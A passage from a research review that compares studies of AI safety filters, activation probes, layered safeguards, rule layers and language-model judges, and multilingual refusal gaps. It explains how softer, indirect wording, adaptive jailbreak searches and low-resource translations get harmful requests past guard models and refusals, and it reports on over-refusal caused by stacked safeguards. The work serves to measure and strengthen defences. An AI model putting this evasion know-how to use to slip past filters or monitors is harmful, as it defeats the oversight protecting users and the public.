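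These ratios support Karne less strongly than they appear to, because the labels behind them are crude. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and as an answer otherwise. When they had another language model check 135 of these supposed answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. If a filter misses one of those requests, the filter has failed but the model has not, so it isn't a joint failure.

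### Two filters are hardly better than one

Karne tested whether a second filter catches what the first one misses, using all 21 pairs of the seven filters and counting a request as caught if either filter flagged it. With each filter at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding WildGuard helped very little.

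Keeping a pair's overall false-positive rate at 1% means each filter must flag fewer requests than it would alone. Under this limit, the best pair missed 163 requests, and all seven filters together missed 184. Averaging two filters' scores, instead of letting either one flag a request, beat the best single filter for only one pair, again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

Fifteen of the 21 filter pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, but the excess was never more than about 13%. Stacking filters helps less than hoped here mainly because each filter alone misses so many of these requests, and sharing the false-positive budget makes each one miss more.

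The small excess is still compatible with a strong shared weakness. Gemma answers all 344 requests once someone softens them, so the selection has already removed the blunt requests that nearly every filter catches. Eckhardt and Lee's formula attributes dependence to variation in difficulty, and requests that are all fairly hard vary less. The result also covers only ordinary rewording, and an attacker who adapts to the filters could make them fail together more often.

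### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Karne's explanation is that the model and the filters all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. Explicit requests for dangerous help are usually harmful, so the cue works well on typical examples, but it fails when someone asks for the same help indirectly.

To look for this cue inside Gemma, Karne compared its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new request's position along it is its "harm reading", measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Readings for the 344 requests fell by 3.8 on average from the blunt wording to a softer wording that Gemma answered. Latent Guard's threshold on this scale is 2.1, so it misses most of the requests that Gemma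 answers. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened.

These readings show that internal signs of harm vary with the wording, but not that the wording determines the verdict. To test that, Karne used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it processes a text, without changing the text. The pattern was the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of the same requests. Karne calculated it from half of the requests and tested it on indirect versions of the others, using only those that Gemma had answered.

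Without steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests. Adding half of the average difference raised this to 91%, and adding the full difference raised it to 100%. Adding a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect.

The pattern may have contained information about harm, so Karne removed the part that lay along the filter's harm direction. At full strength, the pattern still raised the flag rate to 85%. Another pattern, calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, raised it to 96%, which suggests that directness alone can push Qwen3Guard towards an "unsafe" verdict.

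Karne describes the steering result as consistent with the explanation, but not proof of it. Removing one direction may leave other information about harm in place. The test also covers only one filter. The rewording experiment shows that wording affects Gemma's refusals, but Karne did not steer Gemma to test which internal signal is responsible.

Mishra and colleagues accept this explanation for some filters that read activations and propose a different one for others. Their test relies on models often disagreeing about which requests to refuse. If a filter responds only to the request, its scores should not predict which of two disagreeing models refused. Their measure of how well the scores predict this is 0 for a filter that gives the same scores whichever model it reads, and about 0.49 for a model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.05 when it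 read the end of the user's request, but 0.42 when it read the last position before the reply, where it was largely detecting the model's decision to refuse.

A filter that works by detecting the model's planned refusal cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Karne's Latent Guard and linear probe read the end of the request, where the explicitness account fits. The attention probe reads the whole input, including the formatting after the request, so it may partly copy Gemma's decision. That would be consistent with its phi, which is the highest in the table.

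### Can retraining remove the cue?

If filters rely on explicit wording because of their training examples, different examples should reduce that reliance. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answers 105 of those 197 when they are worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

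The table shows the effect of each set of training examples. The first false-positive column covers harmless requests in indirect wording. The second covers harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The last column gives average recall on 24 test sets not used in training.

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | False positives: indirect wording | False positives: alarming words | Recall on other test sets |
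|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No retraining** | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| **Harmful requests as first written** | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| **Harmful requests in three wordings** | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| **Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings** | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the filter then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Its training data contained indirect wording only in examples labelled unsafe, so it learned to flag the wording itself. Adding three wordings of harmless requests to the training data removed most of these false positives and kept most of the gain in recall.

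The false positives on alarming words remained. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are safe examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusals. When the filter had also trained on both kinds of request in three wordings, false positives on alarming words fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%, and recall on the other test sets dropped from 55% to 44%, the same as the untouched filter's. When the filter had trained only on the original wordings, the hard negatives reduced its recall on answered requests from 42% to 4%, far below the untouched filter's.

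Karne attributes this to the style of the hard negatives. Many are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording on such subjects as safe. Harmful requests in the same style then passed the filter more easily.

Karne got better results by adding harmless requests with alarming words to the mixture, in all three wordings, and penalizing changes to the filter's scores on harmless examples. False positives on alarming words fell to 4.8%, while recall on answered requests stayed at 88%. But recall on harmful requests that come with persuasive arguments fell from 36% to 23%, which was still above the unmodified filter's 8%.

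The same recipe raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests from 5% to 90%, but the filter then flagged 13% of harmless requests that contain alarming words. These gains are probably larger than a company would see in practice, because the training and test requests came from the same rewriting process. Qwen3Guard's improvement on the 24 other test sets, from 44% to 52% with the careful mixture, is a better guide. Karne did not retrain the two activation probes or Latent Guard.

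### Where the evidence stops

At least one filter that Karne didn't test has the same weakness. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a filter of that name, lists indirect phrasing without explicit harmful words among the reasons for the filter's misses. But Karne's experiment covers only single requests in English. The explicitness cue might be stronger in a language where a filter recognises only a few alarming words, or weaker in one where it recognises none. Biological threats are also underrepresented, because Karne excluded 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the model used for rewriting refused to rewrite.

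The largest gap is the absence of output filters, since all seven filters judged the request before the model replied. An output filter might do much better, because a harmful answer often states what an indirect request leaves unsaid. Running output filters on Gemma's answers to the 344 requests would be a natural test, but Karne did not do this. Output filters can also be misled. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe, even when the rest of it is harmful.

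## Do different kinds of safeguard fail independently?

If similar filters miss similar requests, an obvious remedy is to combine safeguards that work in different ways. A company might protect one model with a guard model, an activation probe, a statistical test for odd-looking text and hand-written rules. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this to work, and two studies from 2026 measured how well it works with real safeguards.

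### Seven safeguards around an older model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026, revised in November). Two were statistical filters that look for unusual text. Two were activation probes, one reading an early layer and the other a middle layer. The others were a guard model, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and returns a response from the majority.

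For each of 100 harmful goals, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get past a safeguard and draw out a harmful answer. The search adapted to each safeguard separately and ran three times, and an AI grader judged the answers.

With no safeguards, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the altered copies cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, which is no measurable change.

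### Three meanings of "failing together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed ask separately whether two safeguards fail on the same harmful goals, whether they fail on the same prompts, and how often an attack on the whole safeguard stack succeeds. Earlier work tended to merge these questions.

Different ways of measuring whether two filters fail together can give very different results. Suppose an attacker has ten harmful goals, attacks filters A and B separately, and succeeds on the same six goals against each. Counted by goal, the filters fail together on six out of ten, and neither fails alone. But the attacker used different prompts against each filter. If each filter blocks every prompt that beat the other, they never fail on the same prompt, and the count is zero. The attacker might then search for prompts that beat both filters at once and find them for four of the ten goals.

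The formula for joint failure with two difficulty functions concerns the second question, because every safeguard in a deployed system faces the same request. A company that expects determined attackers also needs the answer to the third question, which the other two answers don't provide.

### The same goals: comparison with no safeguards at all

For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the phi correlation between the two safeguards' records of successful goals ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these correlations look like evidence of a large shared weakness.

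A control experiment suggests a simpler explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguards and compared the runs. The average phi between two runs was 0.62. Each run succeeded on about 74 of the 100 goals, so this phi implies that two runs both succeeded on about 67, compared with 55 if their successes were unrelated. Since there were no safeguards to share a flaw, the agreement must come from the goals, the attack and the grader.

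Five of the 15 pairs scored above the control average of 0.62, but by at most 0.026. The three comparisons in that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair from the control. Phi was far above zero, which means the safeguards did not fail independently. But two different safeguards did not agree measurably more than two attacks on a bare model did, so these figures are no evidence that any particular pair shares a flaw. The conclusion was the same for a second type of attack, and when a person's labels replaced the grader's on the responses that person reviewed.

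Much of the agreement between safeguards arises because some goals are easier to achieve than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each goal succeeded against the bare model, the average phi fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model in which the safeguards had only goal difficulty in common predicted a phi of 0.487, which is 83% of the actual figure.

These shares vary with the model and the attack. By the first method, difficulty accounted for only 34% of the association on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses far more readily. It accounted for 48% with the second type of attack on Vicuna.

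### The same prompts: four safeguards that did almost nothing

To compare the safeguards on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts from the searches and ran each one through every safeguard and on the bare model. The last column of the table shows the phi between harmful answers with and without the safeguard. A value of 1 means that the safeguard did not change which prompts got harmful answers.

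| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Prompts that drew a harmful answer | Phi with the bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood filter** | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| **Early-layer probe** | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| **Token-anomaly filter** | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| **Middle-layer probe** | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| **Added instruction** | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| **Altered copies** | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| **Guard model** | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

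At thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary harmless text, neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts from this attack. Both therefore returned whatever the model wrote, which is why they have a phi of 1 with each other. This doesn't prove that they have an identical blind spot. The likelihood filter had blocked every prompt from an older type of attack, and the middle-layer probe had blocked 89 of the 100 goals when they were stated plainly.

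On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its phi with the bare model was still 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its phi was 0.52 because many of those would otherwise have succeeded. As with recall in Karne's study, the number of blocked prompts is a poor measure of the harm prevented.

The guard model's phi of 0.07 is the highest value these failure rates allow, so its being close to zero is not evidence of independence. The guard either blocks a prompt or passes on the model's own answer, so any harmful answer that gets past it would also have appeared without it. It is fairer to compare the prompts the guard missed with the prompts the model answered harmfully. The guard missed 14 prompts, and the published rates imply that the model gave harmful answers to 11 of them. If the guard's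 misses were unrelated to the model's answers, the expected number would be 10.3. The result is consistent with independence, but 14 misses are too few to establish it.

### The assembled stack

The full stack of seven safeguards performed about the same as the guard model alone, with attacks succeeding in 2.3% of attempts against the stack and 3.0% against the guard, because the guard was much stronger than the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack of the other six. They predicted that 47.3% of attempts would succeed, which was the share of goals on which separate attacks on each safeguard had beaten all six. The actual rate was 57.3%. The strongest of the six allowed 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

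None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member. On Llama-2, the stack of six safeguards failed in 6.3% of attempts. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best safeguard in the stack failed in 5.3% of attempts on its own.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Two attacks on the bare model each succeed on about 74% of goals, but both succeed on only about 67%. For two useless safeguards attacked separately, this method would therefore predict that the pair fails on 67% of goals, when the true rate would be 74%. The two probes, which did almost nothing, gave nearly the same result, with 67% predicted and 75% measured. Luck can lower the prediction further when six separate attacks are combined.

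The August version of the paper had reported the opposite. It predicted a failure rate of 19% for the stack of six, but its search found no prompt that passed every safeguard. The revision corrected a fault in how the searches were randomised, and it used different data to set the filters' thresholds. The reversal is a good reason to distrust a stack when the only evidence of its safety is a failed attack.

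Stacking the safeguards also made refusals of harmless prompts much more common. The bare model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change what the model reads or writes, so later ones in the stack process different text than they do when tested alone.

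A better-designed stack can help more. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) combined an input defence with an output check. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 74.3% of the time against the bare model, 60.3% and 56.7% against two input defences, and 45.0% against the combination. On a second model, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.7%. The paper did not test the adaptive attack against the output check alone, so the gain may come from that check rather than from combining different kinds of safeguard.

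### Fixed rules and language-model judges

The safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack read Vicuna's activations, alter its input, or inspect text by statistical or learned methods. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared two less similar mechanisms, a rule layer that matches text against hand-written patterns and a language model asked to judge whether something is dangerous. Four models served as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

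The judges and the rules checked 1,119 actions that AI agents might take on a computer, such as running a command. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of them. The study measures dependence between two filters, because it had no guarded model whose refusals could be counted and no attacker adapting to the safeguards.

Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would miss as few dangerous actions as the real pair does:

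equivalent layers = log(share that both miss) / average of log(miss rate) over the two layers

Two layers score 2 if they fail independently, but only 1 if they miss exactly the same actions, because the second layer then catches nothing that the first one misses.

Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. Dividing log(0.052) by log(0.105) gives about 1.32, so on a log scale the second judge added about a third as much protection as an independent judge with the same miss rate would have.

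The rule layer missed about 75 actions, more than either of those judges, but pairing it with a judge worked much better than pairing two judges. When Yang combined it with one of them, only 7 actions got past both, compared with about 8 expected if the two failed independently. That gives 2.06 equivalent layers.

Judges could also refer an action to a person, which these figures count as a catch, although a referral gives no protection if nobody reviews it. If referrals count as misses, any two judges amount to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. The median phi was 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Counting referrals as catches widens the range for two judges to 1.2–1.6, mainly because the OpenAI judge refers far more actions than the others.

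Choosing judges from different companies did not make them independent. A DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other four was worth 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as a pair of Anthropic judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similar dependence in a larger panel that labelled 1,000 items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By a different measure, which treats the judges as voters, the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes.

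The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because the first test had used a newer version of that model, but pairs of judges still amounted to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with a judge to 1.9 to 2.2.

None of this proves that rules and judges fail independently. Yang formally tested whether any dependence was too small to matter, and the test did not show that it was. For one of the pairs, the data were too imprecise to tell whether the odds of one layer missing were about half as high, or more than twice as high, when the other layer also missed than otherwise. Yang therefore concludes only that the study detected no dependence.

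### When independence is not enough

The test actions came from three collections. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of them. In the third, which covers cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) because its standard rules were not written for that field. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other safeguard misses, even if the two fail independently.

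The number of equivalent layers can hide this weakness. If one layer misses 53% of dangerous actions and another misses 5%, the pair scores 1.65 even when the first layer misses every action that the second does. On the third collection, the rule layer and a judge scored 1.75 to 2.05, but such complete overlap would have given 1.54 to 1.73. The collection's 87 actions are too few to show on their own that the rules are less dependent on the judges than the judges are on one another.

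Improving the rules did not help the stack either. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the judges had already caught every additional action the new rules flagged.

All three collections came from the same project as the rules, so Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code samples from another team. Every layer missed more than half of them, and the rules missed 431. The rules' and judges' failures were now clearly related, about midway between independence and complete overlap, although pairs of judges overlapped more. Variation in the samples' difficulty accounted for most of the extra overlap between rules and judges. Some samples may have had no sign of risk that any layer could detect.

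Yang also estimated that difficulty accounts for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the dependence between judges. The method rates an action as difficult if the other safeguards miss it, so the estimate depends on which other safeguards the researcher includes. The rule layer's misses, for example, are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model, and including them lowers the estimate. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the remaining dependence could come from a shared flaw or from difficulty that the method didn't capture.

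Yang tested for one possible shared flaw by checking whether disguised commands were more likely to fool two judges at once. They were less likely to, but so few disguised commands fooled two judges that the test could have detected only a strong effect.

### Why the same guard can look independent or dependent

The August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper names the guard model as Llama Guard 3. In their test on identical prompts, it missed 14 of 800, and its misses seemed unrelated to the language model's answers. In Karne's test, the same filter missed more than nine in ten of the requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

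The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different kinds of request. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard model blocked 98% of the plain requests and 96% of those modified by the first attack. Vicuna answered some goals much more readily than others, but all of them were about equally easy for the guard to block, so the covariance was close to zero. In Karne's test, softer wording made requests harder for the guard to catch and made Gemma more likely to answer them.

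Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack, which used a language model to rewrite requests, supports this explanation. It succeeded against the guard in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first attack, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. It succeeded in 22% of attempts against the bare model, so the guard gave little protection, though this comparison may somewhat understate the guard's effect because attacks on safeguards involved extra searching. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the rewritten requests looked harmless to the guard, while it recognised the first attack's prompts as attempts to get around the rules. Karne's indirect requests seem to exploit the same weakness, even though no attacker adapted them to the filter.

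Another difference is that Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard checked the model's responses as well as the prompts. It may also have been stricter than Karne's version, which flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's system refused 26% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones with the guard in place, compared with 8% without it. Some of the guard's better record may therefore come from the extra check or a stricter setting.

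Under natural rewording, mixing kinds of filter made little difference. Based on Karne's published figures for the 344 requests, two filters that read text missed on average about 5% more requests together than independence would predict, and two that read activations missed about 6% more. A pair with one of each kind missed about 3% more. Selecting only requests that Gemma had answered keeps every excess small.

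Mishra and colleagues also found many requests, reworded to be persuasive, that both Llama Guard 3 and an activation filter missed. The totals were 366, 411 and 568 for the three models examined, but they include many requests whose replies the study's crude labelling wrongly counted as answers.

Neither Karne nor Mishra and colleagues tested a rule layer like Yang's on reworded requests. Rules that flag alarming words would probably miss many of these requests too, because softer wording tends to remove those words.

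## In which languages do models refuse less, and why?

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that GPT-4 and other models often refused a harmful request in English but answered it in a low-resource language. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report that the usual explanation is the shortage of training data in these languages.

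Newer tests find the same pattern in some models and the opposite in others. As in the earlier two-language example, language can add to joint failures only if the model's own failure rate differs between languages.

### Three small models in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 572 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into 22 other languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

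On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The table shows the refusal rates for eight of the 23 languages.

| Language (resource level) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English (high)** | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| **Japanese (high)** | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
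| **Korean (medium)** | 77.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| **Hindi (medium)** | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| **Swahili (low)** | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| **Burmese (low)** | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| **Yoruba (low)** | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |
| **Amharic (low)** | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

The amount of text a language has on the web only roughly predicts how often models refuse in it. Llama refused less often in Japanese than in Hindi, and Gemma refused almost as often in Swahili as in Japanese. Qwen and Llama refused least often in Amharic, while Gemma refused least often in Burmese.

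The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so in most cases they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. Qwen was an exception in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so whether it refused depended little on whether the request was harmful.

### Is the harm still detectable inside the model?

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because nothing in its activations marks the request as harmful, or because something does but fails to trigger a refusal. The model's output looks the same in both cases, so Aziz and colleagues examined the activations.

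They calculated a "harmfulness direction" much as Karne did for the harm reading, but from requests in the ten high-resource languages. A request's score is its position along that direction. To check that the direction affects refusals, they removed it from the activations while the models processed harmful requests in high-resource languages. Qwen then refused almost none of the requests, and Gemma and Llama refused fewer than 15%.

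The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the models rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, the models refused more often, but low-resource languages required a larger addition than high-resource ones. An activation probe with a threshold set on English could miss the same requests because of their lower scores.

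The separation may look better than it is because the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Those are easier to distinguish from requests for dangerous help than harmless requests on the same sensitive subject would be. The direction may also partly reflect explicit wording, since Karne's harm readings fell when the wording softened.

### Recalibration with a few examples

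If the scores have mostly shifted, a new threshold should recover much of the lost performance. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved the classification of other requests in that language.

They then used the scores to change the model's behaviour without altering its weights. A small classifier, trained on the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, uses the model's activations to label each request harmful or harmless. As the model writes its reply, the system adds the harmfulness direction if the request was labelled harmful and removes it if the request was labelled harmless.

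Across the six low-resource languages, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests rose from 70% to 91%, Qwen's from 29% to 63%, and Llama's from 33% to 48%. Without the examples in the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's refusals fell from 33% to 24%.

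A shifted score doesn't explain all the remaining failures. For Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests harmless, which better calibration might fix. For Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% correctly, but the model still did not refuse after the system added the direction. In Amharic, this happened with 52% of all harmful requests to Qwen. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, which shows that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures, but not that recognition is intact in every language or that a stronger signal always produces a refusal.

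### When English is the weakest language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 requests from MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, ten times in each of ten languages. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the 1.9 million responses.

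In 22 of the 61 configurations, the share of unsafe responses was highest in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations from xAI, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations from Anthropic. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models behaved more as earlier research would predict, and their share of unsafe responses was often highest in Swahili or Javanese.

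The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because it counts the same model separately at different settings even though the model behaves similarly at each. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English was the weakest language for 6 of the 16 models. The reversal also matters little in practice for DeepSeek, since only about 3% of its responses across all ten languages were unsafe.

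### Separating the model, the request and the language

A raw failure rate mixes several causes. A model may be unsafe in general, a request may be hard to refuse in any language, or a particular translation may cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their formula for the probability of a safe response is:

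P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this request has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

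Suppose a model's robustness exceeds a request's difficulty by 1, and α is 2. In English, the model responds safely 88% of the time. In a language with a γ of 0.5, the rate drops to 73%. If the request also has a τ of 1 in that language, the rate drops to 27%.

The data alone can't determine all these numbers, because raising γ has the same effect as raising τ for every request. Zhang and colleagues therefore set γ, δ and τ to zero in English, used 40 requests that behave similarly in all ten languages as anchors, and assumed that τ is close to zero unless the data clearly indicate otherwise. Using English as the reference hardly affects the reversal. With any of the other nine languages instead, English was still the weakest for 19 to 22 configurations.

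In this dataset, the language of a request barely predicts whether the response will be safe. Predictions based only on language had an AUROC of 0.53, where chance is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for predictions based only on the model. The non-reasoning Grok models were the least robust of all, and most of them were slightly safer outside English.

In the low-resource languages Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of the non-anchor requests, respectively, had a τ larger than the language's general effect, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Models also responded less consistently to repeats of the same request in low-resource languages, so a test that sends each request once is less reliable there.

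Some of the large gaps come from translation errors in the test. The Bengali version turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up, which produced one of the highest τ values in the study. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

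Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on XSafety, another multilingual test, with 53 of the configurations. English was again the weakest language for 22 of them, but this group had eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The researchers take the result as evidence that the reversal is not specific to one dataset or one company. The change in the group also means that the requests in a test can affect which models appear weakest in English.

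### Do the languages or the requests explain the disagreement?

The choice of languages can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because both tested Swahili. The small open models refused far less often in Swahili than in English, whereas the Grok models gave fewer unsafe responses in Swahili.

A better test compares different models on the same requests in the same languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) did this with eight open models, using 200 requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and 500 from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, in 44 languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The "translated" columns are averages across the translated versions.

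| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| **Olmo-3.1-32B** | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| **Apertus-70B** | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
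| **Apertus-8B** | 8.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| **Apertus-v1.5-8B** | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, refused much less outside English, while Llama refused least in English on both datasets. Since the requests, languages and judge were the same, the difference must come from the models. Whether Gemma refused less in English or in other languages depended on the dataset, so the requests matter too, although its 6.5% on HarmBench amounts to only 13 answers.

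Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful terms in each request with a blank, translated the rest and filled the blank with new terms, so the translated requests differ from the English originals in more than language. When the new terms were local names and events, most models answered slightly fewer requests. But many of the requests they did answer were ones they had not answered with generic terms, so a test that only translates English requests would miss these failures.

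### Are larger and newer models more even?

Aziz and colleagues tested small models from 2024, so newer or larger models might not have the same gap. The evidence on size is mixed. Apertus-70B, from a Swiss research initiative, was no safer on translated prompts than the 8-billion-parameter version. But *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger Llama and Qwen models did better than smaller ones in European languages.

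Newer training seems to help more. Apertus-v1.5-8B answered far fewer translated requests than the earlier model of the same size. Part of the improvement is general caution, because the new version also refused 25–30% of closely matched harmless requests, up from 10–12%. GPT-OSS-20B refused even more of them, between 32% and 45%. A model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. On HarmBench, Qwen3.5-27B answered almost no harmful requests in any language and refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones.

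*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compared several generations of small Qwen models that process images as well as text. Larger and newer models gave fewer harmful answers overall, but the reduction was greater in high-resource languages, so the gap between languages widened.

### Refusals and harmful answers are different measures

The two studies also measure different things. Aziz and colleagues measured how often a model refuses, and their judge counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gives unsafe help, and they excluded incoherent replies. If a model produces nonsense in a low-resource language, its refusal rate falls in the first study, but its rate of unsafe help does not rise in the second.

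*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested this distinction on the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, plus Cohere's multilingual Aya-23-8B. Each model received 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. The "unclear" column counts replies that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Answered in English | Answered in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
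|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| **Aya-23-8B** | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

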